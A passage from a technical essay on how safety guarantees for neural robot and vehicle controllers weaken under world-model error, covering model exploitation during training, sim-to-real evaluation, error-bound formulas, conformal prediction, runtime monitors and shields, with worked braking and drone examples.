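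This is a good reason to combine testing with proof. After an update, the verifier can repeat the proof for the new network, and the evidence about tyre grip remains useful as long as the new policy uses the brakes in the same way. Brake tests also produce measurements, which are more informative than a count of failures. If the deceleration averages 7 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit of 6 m/s² is more than three standard deviations below the average, and for a normal distribution about one braking in 2,300 would fall below it. However, this figure depends on the shape of the distribution far from the average, which is very hard to determine from a few hundred tests.

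### Policies that exploit the model's errors

Training a policy in a world model also pushes it towards situations where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is. Researchers call this model exploitation.

A model that is right on average can still be wrong about the policy that training selects. Suppose 1,000 braking policies would all stop a real car in 43 m. The model's prediction for each policy is off by an independent random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. The training program picks the policy with the shortest predicted distance, which will typically be about 39.8 m. The model is therefore wrong by more than 3 m about the policy that will be used, although an engineer who checked a random sample of the policies would find a typical error of 1 m or less.

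*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in reality and J′(π) the total it earns in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

so that the better policy in the model is the worse one in reality. The paper proves that, for any sufficiently rich set of policies, exploitation is possible unless the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or one of the two rates them all as equal. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not help.

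This sounds worse than it is, because the definition counts even negligible reversals. A second theorem deals with reversals in which both differences are larger than some tolerance. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the tolerance is 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. Large reversals are then impossible if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards the total, is at most

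H = 1 + 1/√δ

With an error of 1%, H is 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, the error must be at most about 0.01%. These are worst-case figures, and most models with a 1% error will probably do better, but they show that a low prediction error guarantees little over a long run.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to generate video of what a robot arm's cameras would see after each action, using 30 hours of recordings in which the robot played with objects unsupervised. They then took policies that had learned from ten or fewer human demonstrations and trained them further inside this model. At first, success rates on the real robot improved by up to 65%. With prolonged training, however, policies could keep improving in the model while they got worse on the real robot. Because of small errors about depth or contact, some movements that failed on the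 real robot succeeded in the model, and the policies came to specialise in those movements.

The problem was worse in a model trained on human demonstrations, which nearly all end in success. This model often showed a policy succeeding when it had actually failed. *WoVR* (2026) describes the same error, in which the model shows a successful grasp while the real gripper misses, so training rewards the miss. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to reduce the effect of such errors by penalising actions for which the generated video appears unreliable.

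Yin and colleagues also saw policies exploit a model by learning nonsensical actions and still work well on the real robot. They suggest that the robot never encountered the situations in which the policies would have used those actions. They advise testing on the real robot during training and stopping when results on the robot get worse.

A verifier offers some protection because it assumes the worst error within the bound, so a policy gains nothing from favourable errors. But the bound comes from measurements. If the engineer measured w while a cautious policy flew the drone over open ground, and training then produces a policy that takes a short cut along a wall, nobody has measured the wind where the drone now flies. The engineer needs to take new measurements on flights with the new policy, and to repeat this each time training changes where the drone flies.

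### Robots in simulators and on real tables

Real robot trials are slow and can damage equipment, so developers want to evaluate policies in simulation. Several teams have recently checked how well simulated and real success rates agree. They usually report the correlation across policies, which is 1 if plotting each policy's real success rate against its simulated one gives points on a rising straight line.

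*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *RoboWorld* (2026) used neural networks that generate video, as Yin and colleagues did. *WorldComposer* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) describe simulated scenes modelled on real ones.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 18 policies, each with 20 real and 50 simulated trials | 0.877 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, each in 90 matched sessions | 0.983 |
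| *WorldComposer* | 4 types of policy on 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *SimFoundry* | 3 policies stacking dishes | 0.883 |

In *RoboWorld*, the simulated ranking of eight policies also closely matched a leaderboard of real trials, and the correlation improved as the researchers added simulated trials. These results are impressive for choosing among policies but much less useful for a safety claim, because a simulator can rank policies correctly and still be far off about how often each one succeeds. In the dish-stacking task, one policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. The correlation of 0.883 for that task means little because it comes from only three policies, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would reach that value about one time in six. Even a simulator with a correlation of 1 could halve every failure rate. A policy that really fails in 8% of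 runs would then fail in 4% of simulated runs and appear to meet a specification that allows 5%.

It also matters whether a world model underestimates or overestimates a policy's success. In the reconstructed scenes of *DREAM* (2026), policies succeeded 7 to 14 percentage points less often than on the real robot, except in one case where the rates were equal. Such underestimates are inconvenient but cautious. Neural world models often overestimate success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared 5 real with 11 simulated runs for each task and policy, and both of the models it tested made the tasks look easier than they were. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a slight bias in the same direction, even though all 20 starting positions for each task came from the range used to train the simulator.

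Further training can reduce a world model's bias toward showing success. The older models tested in *DreamTrue* (2026) tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps. Further training cut the average error in the estimated success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. This error was measured against a conventional simulator, so the remaining gap to a real robot is unknown.

A person or a program also has to judge whether each simulated run succeeded. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *RoboWorld*, language models did this by looking at the generated video. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, cites a test of thirteen broadly similar automatic judges. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If a judge is right 77% of the time on both, a policy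 that never fails will appear to succeed in 77% of runs, and one that always fails will appear to succeed in 23%. These apparent success rates would be wrong but would still correlate perfectly with the true rates.

Li and colleagues also point out that reports rarely state how much the results vary, how often the judge is wrong or how simulated results relate to real ones. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 real trials could, with so few trials, have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence. None of these studies comes close to measuring failures as rare as one in a thousand. Simulation can help developers decide which policies to test in real trials and where to look for failures, but they still need the real trials to learn how a policy performs in reality.

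### Where verified software has failed

Formally verified software has been in use longer than verified neural policies, so it offers some evidence about which assumptions fail in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that run on several computers at once and keep their data in agreement. It found 16 bugs, even though each program had a machine-checked proof of correctness.

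| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting the verified code to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one arrived in parts |
| The specification | 2 | The researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification |
| The verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |

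The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the protocols for reaching agreement. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The proofs therefore seem to have worked very well for what they covered.

Most of the failures came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. One system used an algorithm that requires a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. After a duplicate, a user could read an outdated value. Another system relied on disk writes either finishing or not happening at all, so a crash halfway through a write could prevent the server from restarting.

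One crash occurred in code generated from the verified program. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory trying to list the missed requests. The proof was correct, but its model of the computer had no limit on memory.

The specification bugs are more debatable. The developers of the system that accepted duplicate requests replied that their definition of correctness didn't require it to reject them. Fonseca and colleagues counted this as a bug because applications generally expect protection from duplicates. Either way, a user who knew only that the system was "verified" could easily have expected more than the proof guaranteed.

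Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the unverified systems were much larger, so the study doesn't show how many bugs verification prevents overall. It is more useful for deciding where to test, because the parts with the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts that duplicate messages, interrupt disk writes and check that the verifier rejects false statements. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The system with the least unverified code had no bugs in its connecting layer.

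A neural policy has a similar layer, which consists of the sensors, the code that turns their signals into the network's inputs, and the code that turns the network's outputs into commands. Ivanov and colleagues' verified controllers received misleading laser readings through this layer. Engineers can test it without running the policy. For example, they can cover a sensor, delay a message or send the same brake command twice, then check whether the world model allows the result.

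## Calculating how much of a guarantee survives model error

After measuring a model's error, engineers still have to calculate how much it weakens the guarantee. An error that looks negligible in a single step can remove most of the guarantee over a long horizon.

### When the probabilities are slightly wrong

Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy fails with probability at most one in a million over 1,000 steps, but the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the modeled and true probabilities of any set of next states. If an aisle has a 0.0100 chance of becoming blocked in the model and a 0.0101 chance in reality, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.0001.

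Let ε be the largest such distance in any state, and H the number of steps. To find the effect on a whole run, imagine generating a run of the model and a run of the real system together, so that they agree as often as possible:

1. Two distributions at distance ε have a share of at least 1 − ε of their probability in common. While both runs are in the same state, they can therefore move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
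2. The runs stay identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H.
3. An event can happen in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated. Its probabilities in the model and in reality therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is at most Hε.

With ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, Hε is 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The bound of one in a million proved in the model therefore becomes about 10% for the real system. Tightening the proved bound to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference, because nearly all of the 10% comes from model error.

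*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a more general form of the exact formula, one that also covers models that group similar states together. It also shows that ε alone cannot give a better bound. For example, if the policy never fails in the model but fails with probability ε at each step in reality, the failure probabilities over H steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

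The distance also determines how well an observer can tell the model from reality. An observer sees one run, which is equally likely to come from either, and has to guess which. If the distance over the whole run is 9.5%, even the best guesser is right only 54.8% of the time. A model can therefore be almost impossible to tell from reality in a single run and still weaken a bound on the failure probability from one in a million to about one in ten.

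For model error to add no more than one in a million to the risk over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be at most one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that even a single kind of unmodelled event is that rare takes three billion steps in which it never occurs, or nine and a half years at ten steps a second.

Without a time limit, the bound rises to 100%. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives an example of closely matching states where one can eventually reach a goal and the other never can. In the model, the robot near the ledge had at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling. But if a fault the model omits can throw it over the edge with probability 0.0001 at every step, it will eventually fall.

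### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a similar result for expected reward, called the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose a policy earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, so that the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). If the model has the rewards right, its error in the expected total is at most

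γε / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this formula lets the model misplace a new share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They replaced it with the best possible bound:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For γ = 0.999, the total reward is at most 1,000, and the two formulas give these bounds on the error:

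| ε | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9,990 | 909 |

The new bound never exceeds the maximum total, but it still allows an error of up to 909 out of 1,000, so it is hardly more useful than the old bound of 9,990.

Both formulas require ε to hold in every state. The survey also gives a version for a model that is accurate only on average over its data. This version adds a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data.

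### When the model is occasionally wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a policy that provably meets its specification in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy should meet the specification in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%. The total variation bound also gives 37%, but its ε is an error in the model's probabilities. In the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, ε can be the chance that the next state is not among those the model allows, so the formula suits nondeterministic models, which have no probabilities to compare.

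The formula is pessimistic because it counts every error as a failure, although many may be harmless. But it can overstate the guarantee unless the chance of an error at each step is at most ε whatever happened earlier in the run. Suppose the model is wrong at exactly one step of every run, and each of the 1,000 steps is equally likely to be that step. The chance of an error at any given step is 0.001, yet no run is free of errors, so the 37% is not guaranteed. If the model is instead wrong at every step of one run in 1,000, the chance of an error at any given step is the same, but 99.9% of runs are free of errors. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors depend on each other can rely only on 1 − nε, which is zero here.

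When it rains, a model that assumes dry roads is wrong all day. This is an extreme case of dependence between errors, so it makes more sense to count days than steps.

### How errors grow or shrink

Total variation is a poor measure of small errors in position. If the model predicts that a car is at exactly 20 m and it is really at 20.001 m, the predicted and real distributions do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. For continuous systems, engineers instead bound the distance δ between the predicted state and the real one.

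Let d be the largest error in the model's rate of change, and suppose that two nearby runs separate at a rate of at most L times the distance between them. The existing error then grows while the model adds new error:

dδ/dt ≤ Lδ + d

If the prediction starts from the exact state, this gives

δ(t) ≤ (d/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

Tsukamoto and Chung (2021), in *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability*, derive this bound and compare it with one for contracting systems, in which any two runs approach each other. If they do so at a rate α, the growth term becomes −αδ, and

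δ(t) ≤ (d/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

This never exceeds d/α. The bounds below assume a rate error of 0.01 m/s and L or α equal to 1 per second.

| Time | Nearby runs separate | Nearby runs stay equally far apart | Nearby runs approach each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.7 cm | 1 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 5 s | 1.5 m | 5 cm | just under 1 cm |
| 10 s | 220 m | 10 cm | just under 1 cm |

With several variables, runs may get closer only under a measure of distance that gives some directions more weight than others. This weighting makes the bound larger. If a metre counts three times as much in one direction as in another, a bound of 1 cm grows to 3 cm.

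Policies should use feedback where practical, because repeatedly measuring and correcting the state can make a system contract when it otherwise would not. With the two-neuron policy, the distance between any two runs of the drone shrinks by 20% at each step, so a model error of 1 cm per step never adds up to more than 5 cm. If the drone instead followed a fixed list of commands, the error could grow by another centimetre at every step.

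Where contraction is impossible, predictions should be short. Even in the example where the error grows, it is only 0.65 cm after half a second. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) notes that the exponential bound can still prove safety in model predictive control, where the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead from new measurements. Each plan should end in a state from which the system can stay safe, such as a standstill. Otherwise, a series of safe short plans can lead to a state from which no safe plan exists.

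These bounds apply to hardware if the hardware's error never exceeds d. Tsukamoto and Chung tested their method only in simulation. Part of d is the error of a neural network that imitates an ideal controller. They acknowledge that this error can only be found empirically, and they use the network's error on test data. If conditions change and the error exceeds d, the theorem no longer applies.

### Margins and sets of models

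The simplest way to allow for model error is to prove a stricter bound than the specification requires. If the proof shows that the modeled drone stays within 0.85 m of its path, and the real drone is never more than 5 cm from the modeled one, the real drone stays within 0.90 m. A certificate can also include the margin by meeting its conditions for every velocity within r of the one the model predicts. The wind limit of 2 m/s in the drone's barrier proof is such a margin.

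A single margin has to be large enough for the conditions where the model is least accurate. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) avoids this by using an error bound that depends on the state and action. The bound applies only in a "trusted domain", and the planner chooses only routes that stay inside it.

Another method is to keep every model that fits the measurements and prove the specification for all of them. Interval Markov decision processes do this for probabilities. The car that stopped from 20 m/s in 43.3 m, as its model predicted, needed 93.7 m from 30 m/s instead of the predicted 90 m. Many combinations of brake delay and deceleration fit the test at 20 m/s. If the delay can be anything from 0 to 0.5 s, those combinations give stopping distances of 90 to 97.5 m from 30 m/s, so a proof for all of them would have covered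 the real car.

Both methods can give guarantees about hardware, provided the real error is within the margin or the real system is in the set. Rain can break either condition. In this example, if rain reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the real system is outside the set, because every combination that fits the dry test has a deceleration of at least 4.6 m/s².

### Simulation-gap functions

Engineers often design a controller with a simple model and then test it in a detailed simulator. A simulation-gap function bounds the difference between the model and the simulator for every state and action. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) describes a version for simulators without randomness, and *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents the function with a neural network.

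In March 2026, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extended the method to simulators with random noise. For a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot, they proceeded as follows:

1. They chose sample states close enough together that every possible state was near one.
2. From each sample, and for each of 441 commands, they compared the model's next state with the average of 1,000 simulated ones, one step of 0.01 s later.
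3. They fitted a function that was at least as large as every difference they found, with an allowance for errors in the averages and for states between the samples.
4. They designed a controller to reach a target and avoid obstacles despite any difference up to this bound.

A controller built with the earlier method, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same position, so by the rule of three its collision rate there is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

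The formal guarantee is less convincing. Its stated probability is 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a pendulum, but it covers only the average path. If half the robots swerve left into one wall and half swerve right into another, every robot crashes, yet their average path runs safely down the middle. The argument for the probability also holds for only one state and action at a time, whereas a run passes through many. Finally, the published bound allows an error of about 11 cm per step, although the robot can move at most 1 cm per step. With errors that large, the robot could hit an obstacle whatever the controller did, so it is unclear how the guarantee follows from the published figures.

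The guarantee covers only the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely matches reality, and they leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. The error between model and reality can be as large as the sum of two gaps, one between model and simulator and one between simulator and reality, and they measured only the first. If the real floor becomes slippery, the bound remains valid for the simulator but may no longer hold for the robot.

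### Statistical verification in a simulator

In August 2026, Curcio and colleagues verified their neural controllers by sampling runs of a simulator. They began with a small region of starting states for which a simple linear model gives a safety proof. They trained a policy on this region, tested it on randomly chosen starting states, and added any failures to the training set. When they had 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs would fail, they enlarged the region and repeated the process.

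The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cart with a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. These figures differ mostly because the cart has four variables and the quadrotor has twelve. In both cases, the region became about 1.57 times as wide in each direction, on average. Four policies from more conventional training methods failed in 15% to 54% of quadrotor runs in the enlarged region.

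The team then tested the verified policies on hardware. From 28 cm off target, the policy trained with added noise brought the real cart to rest in 1.7 s, compared with about 19 s for the linear controller. The results are encouraging, but the 1% bound holds only in the simulator, and the paper leaves tighter links to real-world guarantees to future work. Nobody has measured the error in the simulator's probabilities for this quadrotor, but if it were at most 0.0001 at each step, the bound would rise from 1% to about 6% over a ten-second flight of 500 steps.

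The bound also depends on how often each starting state occurs. Starting states in the tests were drawn evenly from the region, but in twelve dimensions less than 1% of the region's volume lies within two-thirds of the distance from its centre to its edge. If real flights nearly always start near the centre, the 1% bound alone guarantees nothing about them. However, a policy that failed near the centre would probably have failed the test too, because runs that start near the edge are supposed to end near the centre.

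### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose an engineer records the largest unexplained sideways push w on each of 99 drone flights. If the next flight takes place under the same conditions, its largest w is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded value.

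If that value is 1.6 m/s, the barrier proof shows that a drone starting at most 0.8 m to the right of its path never gets more than 0.8 m to the right of it. The engineer can therefore be 90% sure of this for the next flight. This confidence covers the whole flight, however many steps it has, because each measurement is the largest error in a whole flight. It also applies to the real drone, because the measurements come from it.

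The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but very strong guarantees require many recorded flights. A failure bound of one in a million requires at least 999,999. The 90% is also an average, so the figure may be much lower on windy days.

Using the bound to design a new controller can invalidate it, because the new controller may cause larger errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. In metres and seconds, it goes like this:

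1. A vehicle starts between 0 and 1 m to the right of a ledge. In the model, it moves at the commanded velocity u. In reality its controls are reversed, and its velocity at position x is −(1 + x)u.
2. The policy that collects the data always commands 0.3 m/s to the left. The vehicle therefore moves right, and every run is safe.
3. The 90% bound on the model error in these runs is about 1.3 m/s.
4. A controller that allows for an error of this size commands at least 0.8 m/s to the right. The vehicle drives left, and every run goes over the ledge within two seconds.

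Reversed controls are an extreme case, but milder versions are common. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies the same problem in settings where a controller's caution changes how nearby people or vehicles behave.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the controller gradually, with new data each time. Suppose the current margin is 1.0 m/s, the new data give an error bound of 1.2 m/s, and each increase of 1 m/s in the margin can raise the error by at most 0.2 m/s. A margin of 1.25 m/s is then enough, because increasing the margin by 0.25 m/s adds at most 0.05 m/s to the error, which brings the bound to 1.25 m/s. The data can come from hardware, so the guarantee can apply to hardware too. But the engineer must know or estimate the figure of 0.2, and the general formula for it gives a value that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

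### When conditions shift

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that a guarantee for the conditions in the training data may fail in others, and it uses a more cautious form of conformal prediction. Somebody has to decide how large a shift in the distribution of errors to allow for, measured as a total variation distance s. If the shift is no larger than s, the probability that the bound holds falls by at most s, so a bound set at 95% still holds with probability at least 90% after a shift of 5%.

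Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured how much a guarantee weakened between simulated and real images in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. A neural network estimated a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image, and conformal prediction gave a set of possible values. Using computer-generated images, they calibrated the sets to contain the true value 90% of the time. On photographs of a physical mock-up, the sets contained the true value for 80.4% of images in soft light and 66.0% in harsh light.

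With a 95% target, the same method still exceeded it on both groups of photographs, so an engineer who checked only that setting would have found nothing wrong. With a 70% target, the sets contained the true value for 10.4% of images in one group and 1.5% in the other. Many of these failures were silent, meaning that the set looked normal.

Chenni and colleagues largely fixed this by using another neural network to make the computer-generated images look like the photographs. The spacecraft's position in each image stayed the same, so its true value was still known. With the method set at 90% again, the sets contained the true value for at least 92.4% of photographs, and silent failures fell from as much as 18.1% to about 3%. But the sets became much larger. In the example images, the region around each point on the spacecraft was about eight to ten times as wide.

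This improvement was measured in tests and is not guaranteed. Calculating the remaining shift would require real images with known positions, which are not available in orbit. The image-altering network had also learned from the test photographs, although without their true positions. A spacecraft may also meet lighting that none of those photographs contain.

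## Checking the assumptions while the policy runs

Engineers collect the data behind an error bound before the system goes into use, and conditions may change afterward. Zou notes that a deployed vehicle must keep checking whether the conditions assumed during its validation still hold, and determine what it means for safety if they don't. A runtime monitor does the first task by comparing the model's assumptions with sensor readings.

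In ordinary software, a monitor can check the requirement itself and stop the program when the requirement is violated. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that this doesn't work for a car, because a collision can't be undone. The monitor has to check a condition that fails before a collision happens, such as "the gap is at least the stopping distance at the current speed".

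### From a proof to a check

The ModelPlex method derives such conditions from a safety proof. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain it with a simple example of a car whose controller sets the velocity v directly. The car is p metres from a wall, and a negative v moves it closer.

1. **Prove the model safe.** The model assumes that the controller runs at least every T seconds and chooses only velocities for which p + Tv > 0. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, proves that p then stays positive forever.
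2. **Derive the conditions.** The prover works out which pairs of consecutive observations the model allows. A new command must satisfy p + Tv > 0. After t seconds, where t is at most T, the new position must be p + vt.
3. **Test them at each step.** Let T be 0.5 s and p be 3 m. A command of −4 m/s passes, since 3 − 2 = 1. A command of −8 m/s fails, since 3 − 4 = −1. If the car drives at −4 m/s for 0.5 s and ends up 0.6 m from the wall instead of 1 m, the motion fails the test.
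4. **Hand over to a fallback if a test fails.** Here the fallback sets the velocity to zero.

The slow work happens in advance, so during use the monitor only puts numbers into a formula. If a step passes both tests, it fits the proved model, and the car is still in a state where the model's proof applies. The monitor therefore checks that the model has covered everything up to the present, but we must still assume that the next step will fit too.

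The fallback can do more about a bad command than about bad motion. The monitor catches a bad command before it takes effect, so the fallback can replace it, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the model then stays safe. Bad motion has already happened by the time the monitor detects it. In this case they prove only that the fallback would have kept the model safe if it had acted from the last good state, 3 m from the wall. The real car is already at 0.6 m, and it has just moved in a way the model rules out.

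### An alarm on the wet road

For the braking car, the assumption to monitor is that it decelerates at 6 m/s² or more. Suppose the car measures its speed ten times a second, to within 0.1 m/s, and starts braking on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s².

In the first 0.1 s of braking, the speed falls by 0.4 m/s, but the readings could show a fall of 0.6 m/s, which is what the model requires. After 0.3 s, the speed has fallen by 1.2 m/s, and the readings can show a fall of at most 1.4 m/s. Allowing for sensor error, the monitor can infer from these readings that the true fall is at most 1.6 m/s. The model requires 1.8 m/s, so the monitor is certain to have raised the alarm by then.

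By then the car has covered 10 m during the brake delay and 5.8 m while braking. It is 27.5 m from the obstacle and travelling at 18.8 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes 18.8² / (2 × 4) = 44.2 m, so the car is 16.7 m short. The brakes are already fully on, so the fallback cannot help. A faster sensor would not help either, because the car was already 16.7 m short when it gave the command to brake.

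Checking earlier is difficult because gentle braking doesn't reveal the limit. If the driver or policy brakes at 2 m/s², the car slows at that rate on both dry and wet roads. To find the limit, the car would have to brake fully for a moment while it is still at least 60 m from the obstacle, then release the brakes if the road turns out to be dry. A rain sensor would give an earlier warning, but it doesn't measure grip.

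A human fallback needs even more time. At 20 m/s, the four seconds that Boeing allowed its pilots correspond to 80 m of road.

### Imperfect sensors and slow drift

When sensors are imprecise, the monitor can only test whether some possible true values close to the readings fit the model. The controller must choose actions that are safe for every possible true value close to the readings. Mitsch and Platzer prove that meeting both conditions preserves safety as long as the sensor's error stays within its stated limit. The error of the laser sensor in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway would have exceeded such a limit whenever a ray bounced off a reflective surface.

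Comparing only consecutive readings can miss a slow change. Suppose that, in the model, another aircraft flies at a constant speed and each reading is within 0.1 of the true value. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2, so readings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 pass every comparison of consecutive readings. But the speed must be at most 0.6 to fit the first reading and at least 0.7 to fit the last. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an estimator that carries forward the bounds from all earlier readings, and it would raise an alarm at the fourth reading.

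In simulation, the monitors still failed to raise some alarms. For a water tank with an imprecise sensor, about 6% of the steps that passed the monitor should have failed. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware test of a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place, and checked them partly by proof and partly with runtime monitors. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. On the hardware, some requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment.

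### Backup controllers and shields

The idea of a monitored fallback is older than ModelPlex. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unreliable main controller runs the system, and a simple, dependable one takes over when necessary. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from Simplex in that its monitors come with a correctness proof and check the motion of the system as well as the controller's commands.

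For the braking car, the backup controller could brake fully. If a switch checks the gap every 0.1 s and the car never exceeds 20 m/s, the main controller can take any action until the gap falls to 45⅓ m. The car can cover another 2 m before the next check, which leaves the 43⅓ m that the backup needs. Engineers only have to verify the switch and the backup, so the main controller can be a network far too large for any verifier. However, the switching distance comes from the same world model as before, so it is wrong on the same wet road.

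A shield makes a similar decision for each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) computes the shield from a Markov decision process. The risk of an action is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. A pre-shield removes every action whose risk exceeds a threshold before the policy chooses. A post-shield lets the policy choose first and replaces an action that is too risky, for instance with braking. If every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky one.

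A threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut that has a 4% chance of collision, and could park safely afterwards. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the shortcut every time, but a robot that takes it 20 times has a 56% chance of colliding at least once.

Shields also rely on the model more heavily than ModelPlex does, because they usually look up the current state in a table and never compare the model's predictions with what happens next. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names this as a key limitation of existing shields. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states that a shield guarantees safety only if the environment conforms to its assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) argued that some model is unavoidable, because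 which actions are safe depends on the state of the environment.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool can replace chance events with an opponent that always makes the worst choice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that shields built on worst-case models like this one can be too cautious to be useful. The paper's driving experiments used a cautious model that was right most of the time. This was enough to enforce the specification in those experiments, but it is too weak an assumption for a proof.

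### Learning with several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of models instead of one. Each comes with a proved controller condition and a ModelPlex monitor. The system takes only actions that are safe in every remaining model, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. If one of the models is accurate, the system provably never leaves the safe states, because no observation contradicts that model, so the system never discards it and takes only actions that are safe in it.

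Suppose the car has two models. Full braking gives exactly 4 m/s² in one and exactly 6 m/s² in the other. At first the car must be ready to brake 60 m from an obstacle. If it brakes fully for a moment on an empty road and measures 6 m/s², it discards the first model and can wait until it is 43⅓ m away. Fulton and Platzer give a version of the algorithm favoring actions that can rule out models, as long as those actions are safe in all remaining models.

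They tested the method on simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations, while an earlier method based on a single model had 204 crashes. The true factor stayed the same throughout each episode and was among the candidates, so the test met the theorem's assumption.

On a damp road that gives 5 m/s², the car would discard both models. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe in every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The theorem assumes this case never occurs, but a program that followed the algorithm literally would remove all restrictions once every model had been shown to be wrong. An engineer should make the program switch to the fallback when no models remain.

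A change in the road causes a failure that is harder to notice. If the car discards the model for wet roads in the morning and it rains in the afternoon, the car will still wait until 43⅓ m to brake. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models whenever the car begins a new subtask, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing after a junction. Restoring the set every few minutes would limit the problem, but the car would drive more cautiously after each reset.

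### A neural network on the motorway

Prebet and colleagues applied these methods to a published case study in which a neural network drives on a motorway. They proved that the car never collides with the car in front or behind, for a journey of any length. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within limits, and it lets the other car accelerate and brake in any way its own limits permit. It assumes that:

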